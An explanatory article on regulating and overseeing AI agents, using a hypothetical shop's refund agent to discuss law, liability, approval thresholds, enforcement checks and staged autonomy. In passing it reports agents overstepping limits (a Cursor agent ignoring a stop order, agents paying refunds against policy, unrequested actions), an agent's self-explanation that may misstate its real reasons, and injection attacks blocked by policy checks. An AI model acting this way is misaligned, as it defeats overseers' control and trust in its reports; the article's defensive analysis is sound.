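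The rule differs outside the EU and could change within it. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions automatically, provided that people can challenge them and obtain human intervention. The EU has considered weakening Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text among member states dropped the proposal.

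### Guidance on agents and AI management

Bengio and colleagues point out that most initiatives for managing AI risk remain voluntary. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is one of the few government documents written specifically for agents. Under the framework, companies should limit an agent's tools and access before it starts, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give users the information they need to use it responsibly.

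The Singapore framework is more specific than Article 14 about when a person should approve an action. It advises companies to choose checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible steps and to check periodically that the human review still works. For the refund agent, the obvious checkpoint is the payment. A shop that ignores this advice faces no penalty under the framework, but existing law still holds the shop responsible for its business.

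In the United States, NIST began work on agent standards in early 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on agent security, then launched a standards initiative. In a separate project, NIST is studying how agents should identify themselves and receive authority to act. NIST has mostly been gathering views so far, and its guidance is voluntary, so companies do not yet have much to comply with.

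The request for information named deliberate attacks, hidden backdoors and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concentrates on the last. Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues want companies to set minimum levels of reliability before an agent leaves testing, and to test it again at regular intervals because model updates can change its behaviour. They would require higher reliability from an agent that acts alone than from one whose work a person approves. For autonomous work in critical infrastructure, they suggest a success rate of between 99.9% and 99.999%. At the shop, a 99.9% success rate would mean five wrong refunds a day, and 99.999% would mean about one every 20 days.

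ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risk and impact, regular monitoring, internal audits and continual improvement. Companies adopt it by choice, but a customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

A certificate shows that an auditor found the company's management system in order, but not how often the agent is wrong, because the standard sets no error rate for agents. The refund shop could hold a certificate and still send £70 for a £40 kettle, so a certificate is evidence of reliability in Shneiderman's sense but not in NIST's. It also does not give the company the EU's presumption of compliance, which only a harmonised standard can give.

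Financial firms already have binding duties of supervision, whatever technology they use. FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to record agents' actions and how to restrict what agents can do. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing rules require a firm to supervise its business properly. A broker whose agent placed unauthorised trades therefore could not defend itself by saying that the advice on agents was optional.

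### Who answers for an agent's mistake?

The company that uses an AI agent is usually considered liable for the agent's actions, though few rulings have tested this. The best-known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot case decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares for a flight to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But according to the page it linked to, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused the request.

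Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

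Princeton's response to NIST goes too far in citing the case as having established that organisations bear legal responsibility for their agents' outputs. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, a company would find it hard to avoid responsibility under the same reasoning if its agent had sent a payment as well as an email.

The ruling also depended on Moffatt having spent money because of the answer. If the refund agent promised £70 by email and the shop then paid the correct £40, a customer who had lost nothing by believing the email would have a weaker claim than Moffatt, at least for misrepresentation. If the agent instead paid the customer £70, the shop could usually ask for the extra £30 back as money paid by mistake, but under English law a customer who had spent it in good faith may have a defence.

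Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether somebody else shares the blame.

The supplier may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software employers used to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal court in California let part of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated a task to it. The court did not decide whether the software had discriminated. But its decision means that a supplier whose AI agent rejects applicants may have to defend the results, as well as the employer.

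EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury or damaged property without proving negligence. It would be little use to the shop or to PocketOS, because it protects individuals and excludes purely financial losses and data used for professional purposes. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

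Much therefore depends on the contract between the shop and its supplier. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law*, a law firm's analysis, notes that agents are hard to fit into liability rules that assume clearly defined roles. If the agent misreads an email, the fault might lie with the model, the software around it, or the shop's choice to let it pay unchecked, but the customer with the cracked kettle should not have to work out which.

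### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people to notice when the algorithm was wrong. Green concluded from the research on human judgement that people mostly can't do this. Later experiments on agents, in which reviewers missed many planted errors, also support his conclusion.

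He also objects that such rules can do harm even when everybody follows them. A public body can defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. The rule gives false reassurance and shifts responsibility from those who chose and built the system to the person operating it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In the shop, the clerk who approved the £70 would be easier to blame than the manager who allowed six seconds per refund.

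*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Article 14 relies on oversight without evidence that oversight works.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to show that using one is appropriate and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the case and reject it. If the people overseeing the algorithm missed most errors, the body could not count them as a safeguard. Green wrote about governments, and a company has no electorate to consult, but a regulator or an outside auditor could demand the same evidence from it.

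One reply to Green is that oversight rules have purposes besides catching errors. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority, and Article 14 requires that they can stop the system. Without both, a clerk who notices the toaster may be as powerless as the Cursor user whose agent ignored an order to stop. Logging duties also help an investigator find out who set the limits and who ignored a warning. These benefits remain even if reviewers catch few mistakes.

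This reply justifies having the rules, but not relying on them to make a bad system safe. Green's proposal and the Act's duties are also compatible, since a company could both prove that its reviewers catch errors and give them a stop button. They conflict mainly when the reviewer is a company's only justification for using a system.

The AI Act contains something close to the first half of Green's proposal. From December 2027, Article 27 will require some deployers to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it, and to notify the authorities of the results. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. The assessment must describe the human oversight, but Article 27 does not expressly require evidence that the oversight works, and it does not give the public a vote. Article 27 mainly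 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge credit or price life and health insurance. A shop that uses an agent to choose its clerks would not normally have to do the assessment.

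## How can a company build oversight into an agent's work?

Laws and standards leave most of the refund agent's design to the shop. Clerks miss many mistakes, so the shop should start with limits that work without anyone watching, and save its clerks for cases those limits can't settle. People who already supervise agents work partly this way. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits beforehand and planned jobs with the agent, and they also watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

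### What the agent may do at all

The shop can let the agent run only part of the process. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) separates carrying out a step from deciding which step comes next. A person, a set of fixed rules or an AI agent can do either. Ordinary software could run the steps of every refund in the same order and use the language model only to read the customer's email. The model could then no longer pay a refund before reading the policy, but the process would stall when a case fit none of the rules.

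An agent that chooses its own steps needs boundaries. Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) call autonomy within such boundaries "framed autonomy" in *Agentic Business Process Management: A Research Manifesto*. A frame is a set of rules within which an agent may decide freely. An operational frame lists the steps to take, such as finding the order, reading the policy, paying the refund and sending an email. A normative frame states what the agent must, may and must not do. For example, it might only forbid the agent to confirm a refund before the payment service does, leaving the agent to choose whether to read the policy or find the order first.

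A company can set a frame for a whole process and then divide it among the agents. If the shop ran five refund agents, for example, it could split its daily spending limit among them. A narrow frame also limits the damage when an attacker manipulates one agent.

The manifesto is a research agenda and leaves open how a company should enforce a frame. It suggests, among other things, rewarding agents for complying and letting them learn which parts of the frame they can give less weight without breaking safety rules or company policy. That might suit a preference for short emails, but it would be a poor way to enforce a refund limit, which the payment system can impose regardless of what the agent has learned.

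Calvanese and colleagues want agents to have three other capabilities:

- Explainability means that the agent can give reasons for its actions, including which earlier events caused them. As the PocketOS agent's "confession" showed, those reasons may not be the real ones.
- Conversational actionability means that the agent can turn a conversation into action. A supervisor could ask how many kettle refunds are waiting and then tell the agent to hold them. Customers also write to the agent, though, so the shop should accept commands only from staff accounts.
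- Self-modification covers both adaptation to a single case and lasting changes to the process. If the order search fails, the agent might adapt by asking one customer for the order number. If it began asking every customer, the process itself would have changed, and a manager should approve that first.

The 22 practitioners whom Vu and colleagues interviewed for the 2025 study wanted similar limits. They said companies should be able to configure an agent's autonomy, allowing it more freedom in low-risk work such as preparing data and tightly restricting system changes and external communications. By that standard, a company should think as carefully about the refund agent's emails as about its payments. One practitioner compared the agent to an employee, who would also need a framework for dealing with difficulties. These are expectations rather than lessons from experience, and only ten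 of the 22 already knew the term "agentic AI".

### What its credentials allow

The agent should have its own account with only the permissions it needs to issue refunds. It can search the orders of the customer who wrote, read the current policy, and refund up to £100 to the card that paid for the order. It can't send money anywhere else, so a fraudster who fools the model can't collect somebody else's refund. After PocketOS, the shop should also check that no folder the agent can read contains any other password or key.

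The payment system also needs a daily cap on refunds. If refunds usually total £190,000 a day, a cap of £230,000 would leave room for a busy day and still stop an agent that started issuing every refund twice.

### Which actions need approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful order for the rules. Software first blocks whatever the company never allows, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends only the remainder to a person. The company sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anybody could undo it. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

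| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order and the policy | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Refund up to £100 | Yes, for an hour | Allow if the automatic checks pass |
| Refund more than £100 | Yes, for an hour | Ask a clerk |
| Refuse a claim | Yes, if the customer objects | Ask a clerk |
| Email the customer | No | Allow set wording, once the payment is final |
| Send money to a new account | Rarely | Never |

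A clerk checks each refusal the agent proposes because a customer with a valid claim may give up if refused. If the agent proposes 250 refusals a day and each takes a minute to check, this takes about four hours of work a day.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends explicit rules for every kind of consequential action, including payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, but not the same rule for all of them.

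Companies already sell agents with tiers like these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator. It asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back so that a person can change its details. The refund clerk needs this option because the right response to a £70 request is usually to change it to £40.

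Companies sell such features, but people may not use them carefully. *Waypoint* (2026) reports that engineers using HULA, a programming tool that requires approval of each plan, approved 82% of the plans it generated. It adds that approval alone doesn't show how carefully anyone read a plan.

The shop should also avoid marking everything "ask", because that only postpones the decision, often to a moment when the person has less time to think. In Yan's experiment, a third group of participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people who approved every action, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

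### Setting the approval threshold

The £100 limit in the table is a guess, and the shop can replace it with a calculation. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, a clerk catches half of them, and each review costs £2 of the clerk's time. A review then has a 1% chance of preventing a loss, so it pays for itself only if the loss would be more than £200. If a wrong refund loses the shop the whole amount, clerks should review refunds above £200 and leave the rest to the agent.

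*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the general rule for software that reads financial documents. Let q be the probability that an item is correct, r the probability that it is still wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Review is worth its cost when c + rL < (1 − q)L. In the shop's case, q is 0.98, r is 0.01 and c is £2, so the condition is 2 + 0.01L < 0.02L. Review is again worth its cost when the loss from an error is more than £200.

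The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. The customer with the broken kettle received £30 too much, not £70, so reviewing a refund like that saves an average of 30p and costs £2. If 4% of refunds were wrong instead of 2%, the threshold would fall to £100, so a shop that doesn't yet know its error rate has a reason to keep the lower limit. Clerks' mistakes raise the threshold. If they turn down 6% of correct refunds and each one costs £5 to put right, review is worthwhile only above about £229.

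Fatigue has a much larger effect:

| Share of wrong refunds that clerks catch | Review pays above |
|---|---|
| 80% | £125 |
| 50% | £200 |
| 20% | £500 |
| 5% | £2,000 |

The bottom row is close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

A lower threshold gives clerks more refunds to review, which tires them and makes them miss more errors. Suppose the shop starts selling fridges and has 200 refunds a day above £200. Forty of them are above £500 and average £800, and the other 160 average £300. One clerk reviews them, and catches half of the errors when reviewing 40 a day but only 20% when reviewing 200. Reviewing all 200 would prevent an average of £320 in losses a day and cost £400. Reviewing only the 40 largest would prevent the same amount and cost £80. The other 160 reviews don't reduce total losses, because the errors they catch are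 offset by those the tired clerk misses among the largest refunds.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found the same effect in a simulation with 125 coding actions. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When that limit was 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and doesn't measure real people. A shop would need figures from its own clerks to find the best number of actions to review.

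*Queue & AI* (2026) models how time spent checking one draft also delays everything behind it, so a draft must be riskier to justify a review when reviewers are busy.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that one refund in ten million loses the shop £70,000. This adds only 0.7p to the average cost of a refund, so it barely affects the calculation. But at 1.8 million refunds a year, the shop has about a one-in-six chance each year of such a loss, and it might not survive one. A limit on refund amounts in the payment system would remove this risk for almost nothing, whereas having clerks review every refund would cost more than £3.6 million a year and, at a 50% catch rate, only halve it.

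The threshold therefore makes sense only for losses the shop can afford repeatedly. It doesn't work for harms with no obvious price, such as emailing a customer's new address to a violent former partner. It also leaves out customers' losses, such as the money a customer loses when the agent refuses a valid claim.

### What software checks before each payment

Giving an agent a policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with a business customer who wanted a refund after a service outage. The company's policy was to offer a free extension first, then a credit, and only then a refund. The agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials of each of the three set-ups, but in one set-up they still paid too early in four trials.

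Fixed rules can stop such payments. The retail policy in *LEANGUARD* (2026), written for simulated customer service, has 17 rules in 97 lines of code. Among other things, they require that the customer has proved their identity and owns the order, that the agent has read the order's status before changing it, and that an order has arrived before it is returned. *LEANGUARD* also allows each confirmation to be used only once. In the shop, this would prevent a second £40 payment on one approval.

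These rules would still allow £70 for a broken kettle. The shop can prevent this by sending the customer a list of the items in the order and asking them to click on the damaged one. The code can then look up the item's price, £40, without relying on the model to identify the item.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how much such checks help. Its system, FORGE, compares each tool call with fixed rules before the call runs and gives the agent a reason when it blocks one. Across three models, success on simulated airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. The agents had the written policy in their instructions both with and without FORGE, so enforcement seems to account for the gain. On retail tasks, which are closer to the shop's work, success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. Each check typically took less than a millisecond.

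Stricter rules prevent agents from completing some ordinary tasks. In a test of hidden instructions from attackers, FORGE's rules tracked whether untrusted text had influenced an action. They cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A shop could accept this for payments if it had enough clerks to handle the blocked cases.

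FORGE's guarantee also holds only if every relevant action passes through the check and the check receives true information. A second login with access to payments, for example, would let payments bypass the check. Even then, the software will enforce any bad rule the shop writes.

Some questions, such as whether a customer's story sounds plausible, are too vague for fixed rules. Cheng and colleagues suggest "hard" rules that always block an action or send it to a person, and "soft" rules that only raise a warning for a language model to weigh. The £100 limit should stay a hard rule. A model can be useful for weighing these warnings, as the automatic check in Claude Code showed by catching many more dangerous commands than people did.

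### What the log records and how to undo a refund

Cheng and colleagues want a log of the agent's whole job, including its goal and permissions, each action and its result, and any approval or correction by a person. A refund agent's log should also include the policy version it used, so that an auditor can tell whether the agent misread the policy or used an outdated version. The practitioners in Vu and colleagues' study wanted only the decision recorded for routine work, but more of the reasoning for complex cases.

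The agent must not be able to edit this log, and the shop shouldn't rely on the agent's own summaries. In their 2026 paper on how oversight degrades the overseer, Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries against the raw record.

The shop should decide how to undo each action before the agent first takes it. During the one-hour hold, a supervisor can cancel a payout. The first email to the customer should therefore say that the shop is processing the refund, and the shop should confirm the refund only after the hold ends. Each refund also needs its own reference number so that the payment service can recognise and ignore a request repeated after a dropped connection.

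The practitioners also wanted a fallback that would let a company return safely to its old process. This may be the most expensive control. A company that has laid off most of its clerks can't easily switch the agent off. It could keep a smaller team and a plan for which claims to handle first, and tell the other customers how long they will wait.

### When the agent must stop

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) is a framework for deciding whether a company's agent is ready for use. It defines failing closed as blocking, holding, narrowing or escalating an action when the authority, evidence, policy or audit record behind it is insufficient. If a refund lacks this support, the agent should hold the payment and pass the request to a clerk rather than refuse the customer.

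The framework's main example is a test in which an agent is asked to pay a supplier $75,000. The person asking may create payment requests, but company policy requires a second approval above $50,000. The agent prepares the payment, and the system holds it and records why. The tester then adds the approval and runs the same request again, and this time the payment should go through. The second run is needed because a system that blocked every payment would pass the first.

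Sure also recommends introducing faults on purpose, such as outdated documents, missing approvals and false entries in an agent's memory. For the refund agent, the tests might include these:

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The policy file is a year old | A clerk decides the claim |
| A £150 refund has no approval | The payment stays unsent |
| The connection drops just after a payment | The software checks whether the money left before trying again |
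| The agent's memory wrongly says the customer sent a photograph | The agent finds no photograph in the case and asks for one |
| The log stops recording | No payments go out |

CAGE-1 scores an agent from 0 to 4 in 12 areas, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour when something fails. A control scores 1 if it depends on manual work, 2 if the company has documented it, 3 if technology enforces it, and 4 if the company also monitors it and can replay the evidence. A written instruction to wait for a clerk's approval would score 2 at most, while a payment system that blocks unapproved payments would score at least 3. Sure wants high-risk areas to reach 3 or 4 before an agent goes live.

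In the $75,000 example, several scores rise from 1 to 4 once the controls are in place. But Sure makes clear that the example is invented, so the scores illustrate the method and aren't evidence that it works.

Fixed tests can't cover every unclear email, so the agent also has to recognise when it should ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proposes that if asking costs c and a mistake costs w, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/w. If the clerk's time costs £2 and a mistake costs £30, the refund agent should ask unless it is at least 93% sure. This rule assumes that the person asked is always right. Real clerks make mistakes, so the agent should ask less often than this.

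DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be and recorded when it asked for help. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once its accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano kept asking until about 91%. When models weren't told their accuracy, most overestimated it. Telling a model how serious a mistake would be helped most when it also reasoned at length before deciding. With both, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Newer models may do better, but a company can't assume that a model will stop asking for help at the level of accuracy the company would choose.

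### Helping clerks to notice mistakes

A person will still need to review some refunds. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep reviewers alert and skilled, based on earlier research on automation and human judgement. They did not test these measures themselves, so the shop would have to test each one with its own clerks.

The clerk can enter a refund amount before seeing the agent's. The screen shows the email and the order, and the agent's £70 appears only after the clerk types £40. This counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, and gives the shop an independent check on the agent. But the clerk now does most of the work the agent was supposed to save. If each refund takes three minutes instead of one, 100 refunds take five hours, so the shop might use this method only for large refunds and a small random sample.

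Batch review groups related actions so that a reviewer can see patterns across them. For example, if 30 refunds all equal the order total, this suggests that the agent is ignoring which item broke. Batches also interrupt reviewers less often. However, if a single button approves all 30 refunds, a reviewer may approve them without checking each one.

To check whether clerks are still paying attention, the shop plants a few false requests in the queue, with payments disabled, and counts how many the clerks reject. This is also the most direct way to measure the catch rate that the approval threshold depends on, but a precise estimate takes time. If a clerk catches 10 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could be from about 28% to 72%. If the clerk catches 50 of 100, it is probably between 40% and 60%, but planting 100 requests at five a day takes 20 working days. The shop should tell clerks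 immediately when they miss one, since feedback helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study catch more defects.

A company can rotate people between tasks before they tire, and between working with the agent and working without it. A clerk who handles refunds unaided every Friday stays in practice and can take over when the agent stops, though the company loses some of the agent's savings on Fridays.

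The reviewer also shouldn't benefit from approving the agent's actions. A company shouldn't pay reviewers a bonus for clearing the queue, or let a manager whose project depends on the agent approve its refunds. A small company may not have enough people to separate these roles fully.

Rotation, planted errors and separate roles have an advantage over warnings and training because they don't depend on clerks noticing when they are tired.

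Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Measures also stop working once people aim for them. If the shop rewards rejections, clerks will reject valid claims, and if it rewards slow reviews, they will leave the screen open while they do something else. The shop could reduce both problems by looking only at results for the whole team and by responding to missed errors with a break or more training rather than a penalty. It would then be harder to identify a clerk who approves every claim without reading it.

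### Widening the agent's authority in stages

CAGE-1 also has five levels of readiness, from a test environment with no real data to an agent that runs approved processes under continuous monitoring. Sure advises most companies to begin with agents that only retrieve information or prepare actions for approval. Cheng and colleagues' four stages follow similar lines, and they say that demonstrated reliability should decide each promotion. Neither proposal gives the numbers a shop would need, so these are invented:

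| Stage | What the agent may do | What it must show before moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Draft refunds, with no access to payments | At most 8 wrong amounts in 3,000 drafts |
| Approval | Prepare payments for clerks to release | The same result on live cases, and no obedience to planted fraudulent emails |
| Limited | Pay up to £20 alone on single-item orders | Three months of good weekly samples |
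| Wider | Pay up to £100 alone | Continued good samples |

If the shop finds 8 errors or fewer in 3,000 drafts, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.5%, as long as its checkers recognise every error. An agent that got 2% wrong would make about 60 errors, so it would stay in the trial. The shop should set separate minimums for unusual orders and for consistency. It could test consistency by running each of 200 old emails five times, as the Princeton researchers did with their tasks.

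The company also needs a way to reduce the agent's autonomy when its work gets worse. Suppose an auditor checks 100 finished refunds a week, and three or more errors send the agent back to the approval stage. If the true error rate is still 0.5%, this will happen by chance in about 1.4% of weeks, or less than once a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, the first week's sample will trigger the change about 88% of the time. Software should make the change automatically, because a manager under pressure to save money will be tempted to wait another week. A named person should make any decision to increase the agent's autonomy.

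An incident should have the same effect even if the weekly sample looks good. The shop might count as an incident any payment that got past a limit, or any attempt by the agent to use a login that wasn't its own.

A company should return an agent to the trial stage whenever its model changes. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ enough that a shop replacing one with the other could turn a cautious agent into a bold one without changing its instructions. The repeat trial can be quick, because the shop can run the new model on the 3,000 old emails whose correct refunds it already knows. The contract needs to require the supplier to announce model changes, or the shop won't know when to repeat the trial.

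Cheng and colleagues' framework remains untested in production. The best evidence is for narrower controls, especially the automatic checks that researchers have tested on simulated customers.

### What the shop can't supply for itself

Shneiderman's definitions sort these controls by where they come from:

| Shneiderman's term | Source | Controls for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Technical practices | Limited credentials, automatic checks, logs, reversal, fault tests, trials on old cases |
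| Safe | Management | Approval rules, planted errors, rotation, separate roles, reviews after incidents, decisions on promotion |
| Trustworthy | Independent oversight | Outside audits, regulators, insurers |

The shop can build everything in the first two rows. It can also prepare for the third by keeping records that an outsider could check, and the replays in CAGE-1 would help with this. But the shop chooses the tests, employs the people who score them and decides what to do about a bad result. Sure notes that CAGE-1 is not a certification, and a shop that gives itself a 4 for human oversight has no independent evidence for that score.

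An outsider can also question the shop's policy. The internal controls all check only whether the agent follows it. Suppose the policy is to refuse refunds for damage reported after seven days, although the law gives customers longer. The agent could apply the policy correctly, the clerks could approve every refusal, and the log would be complete. Only a regulator, a court or an auditor asked to look beyond the policy would count those refusals as mistakes.
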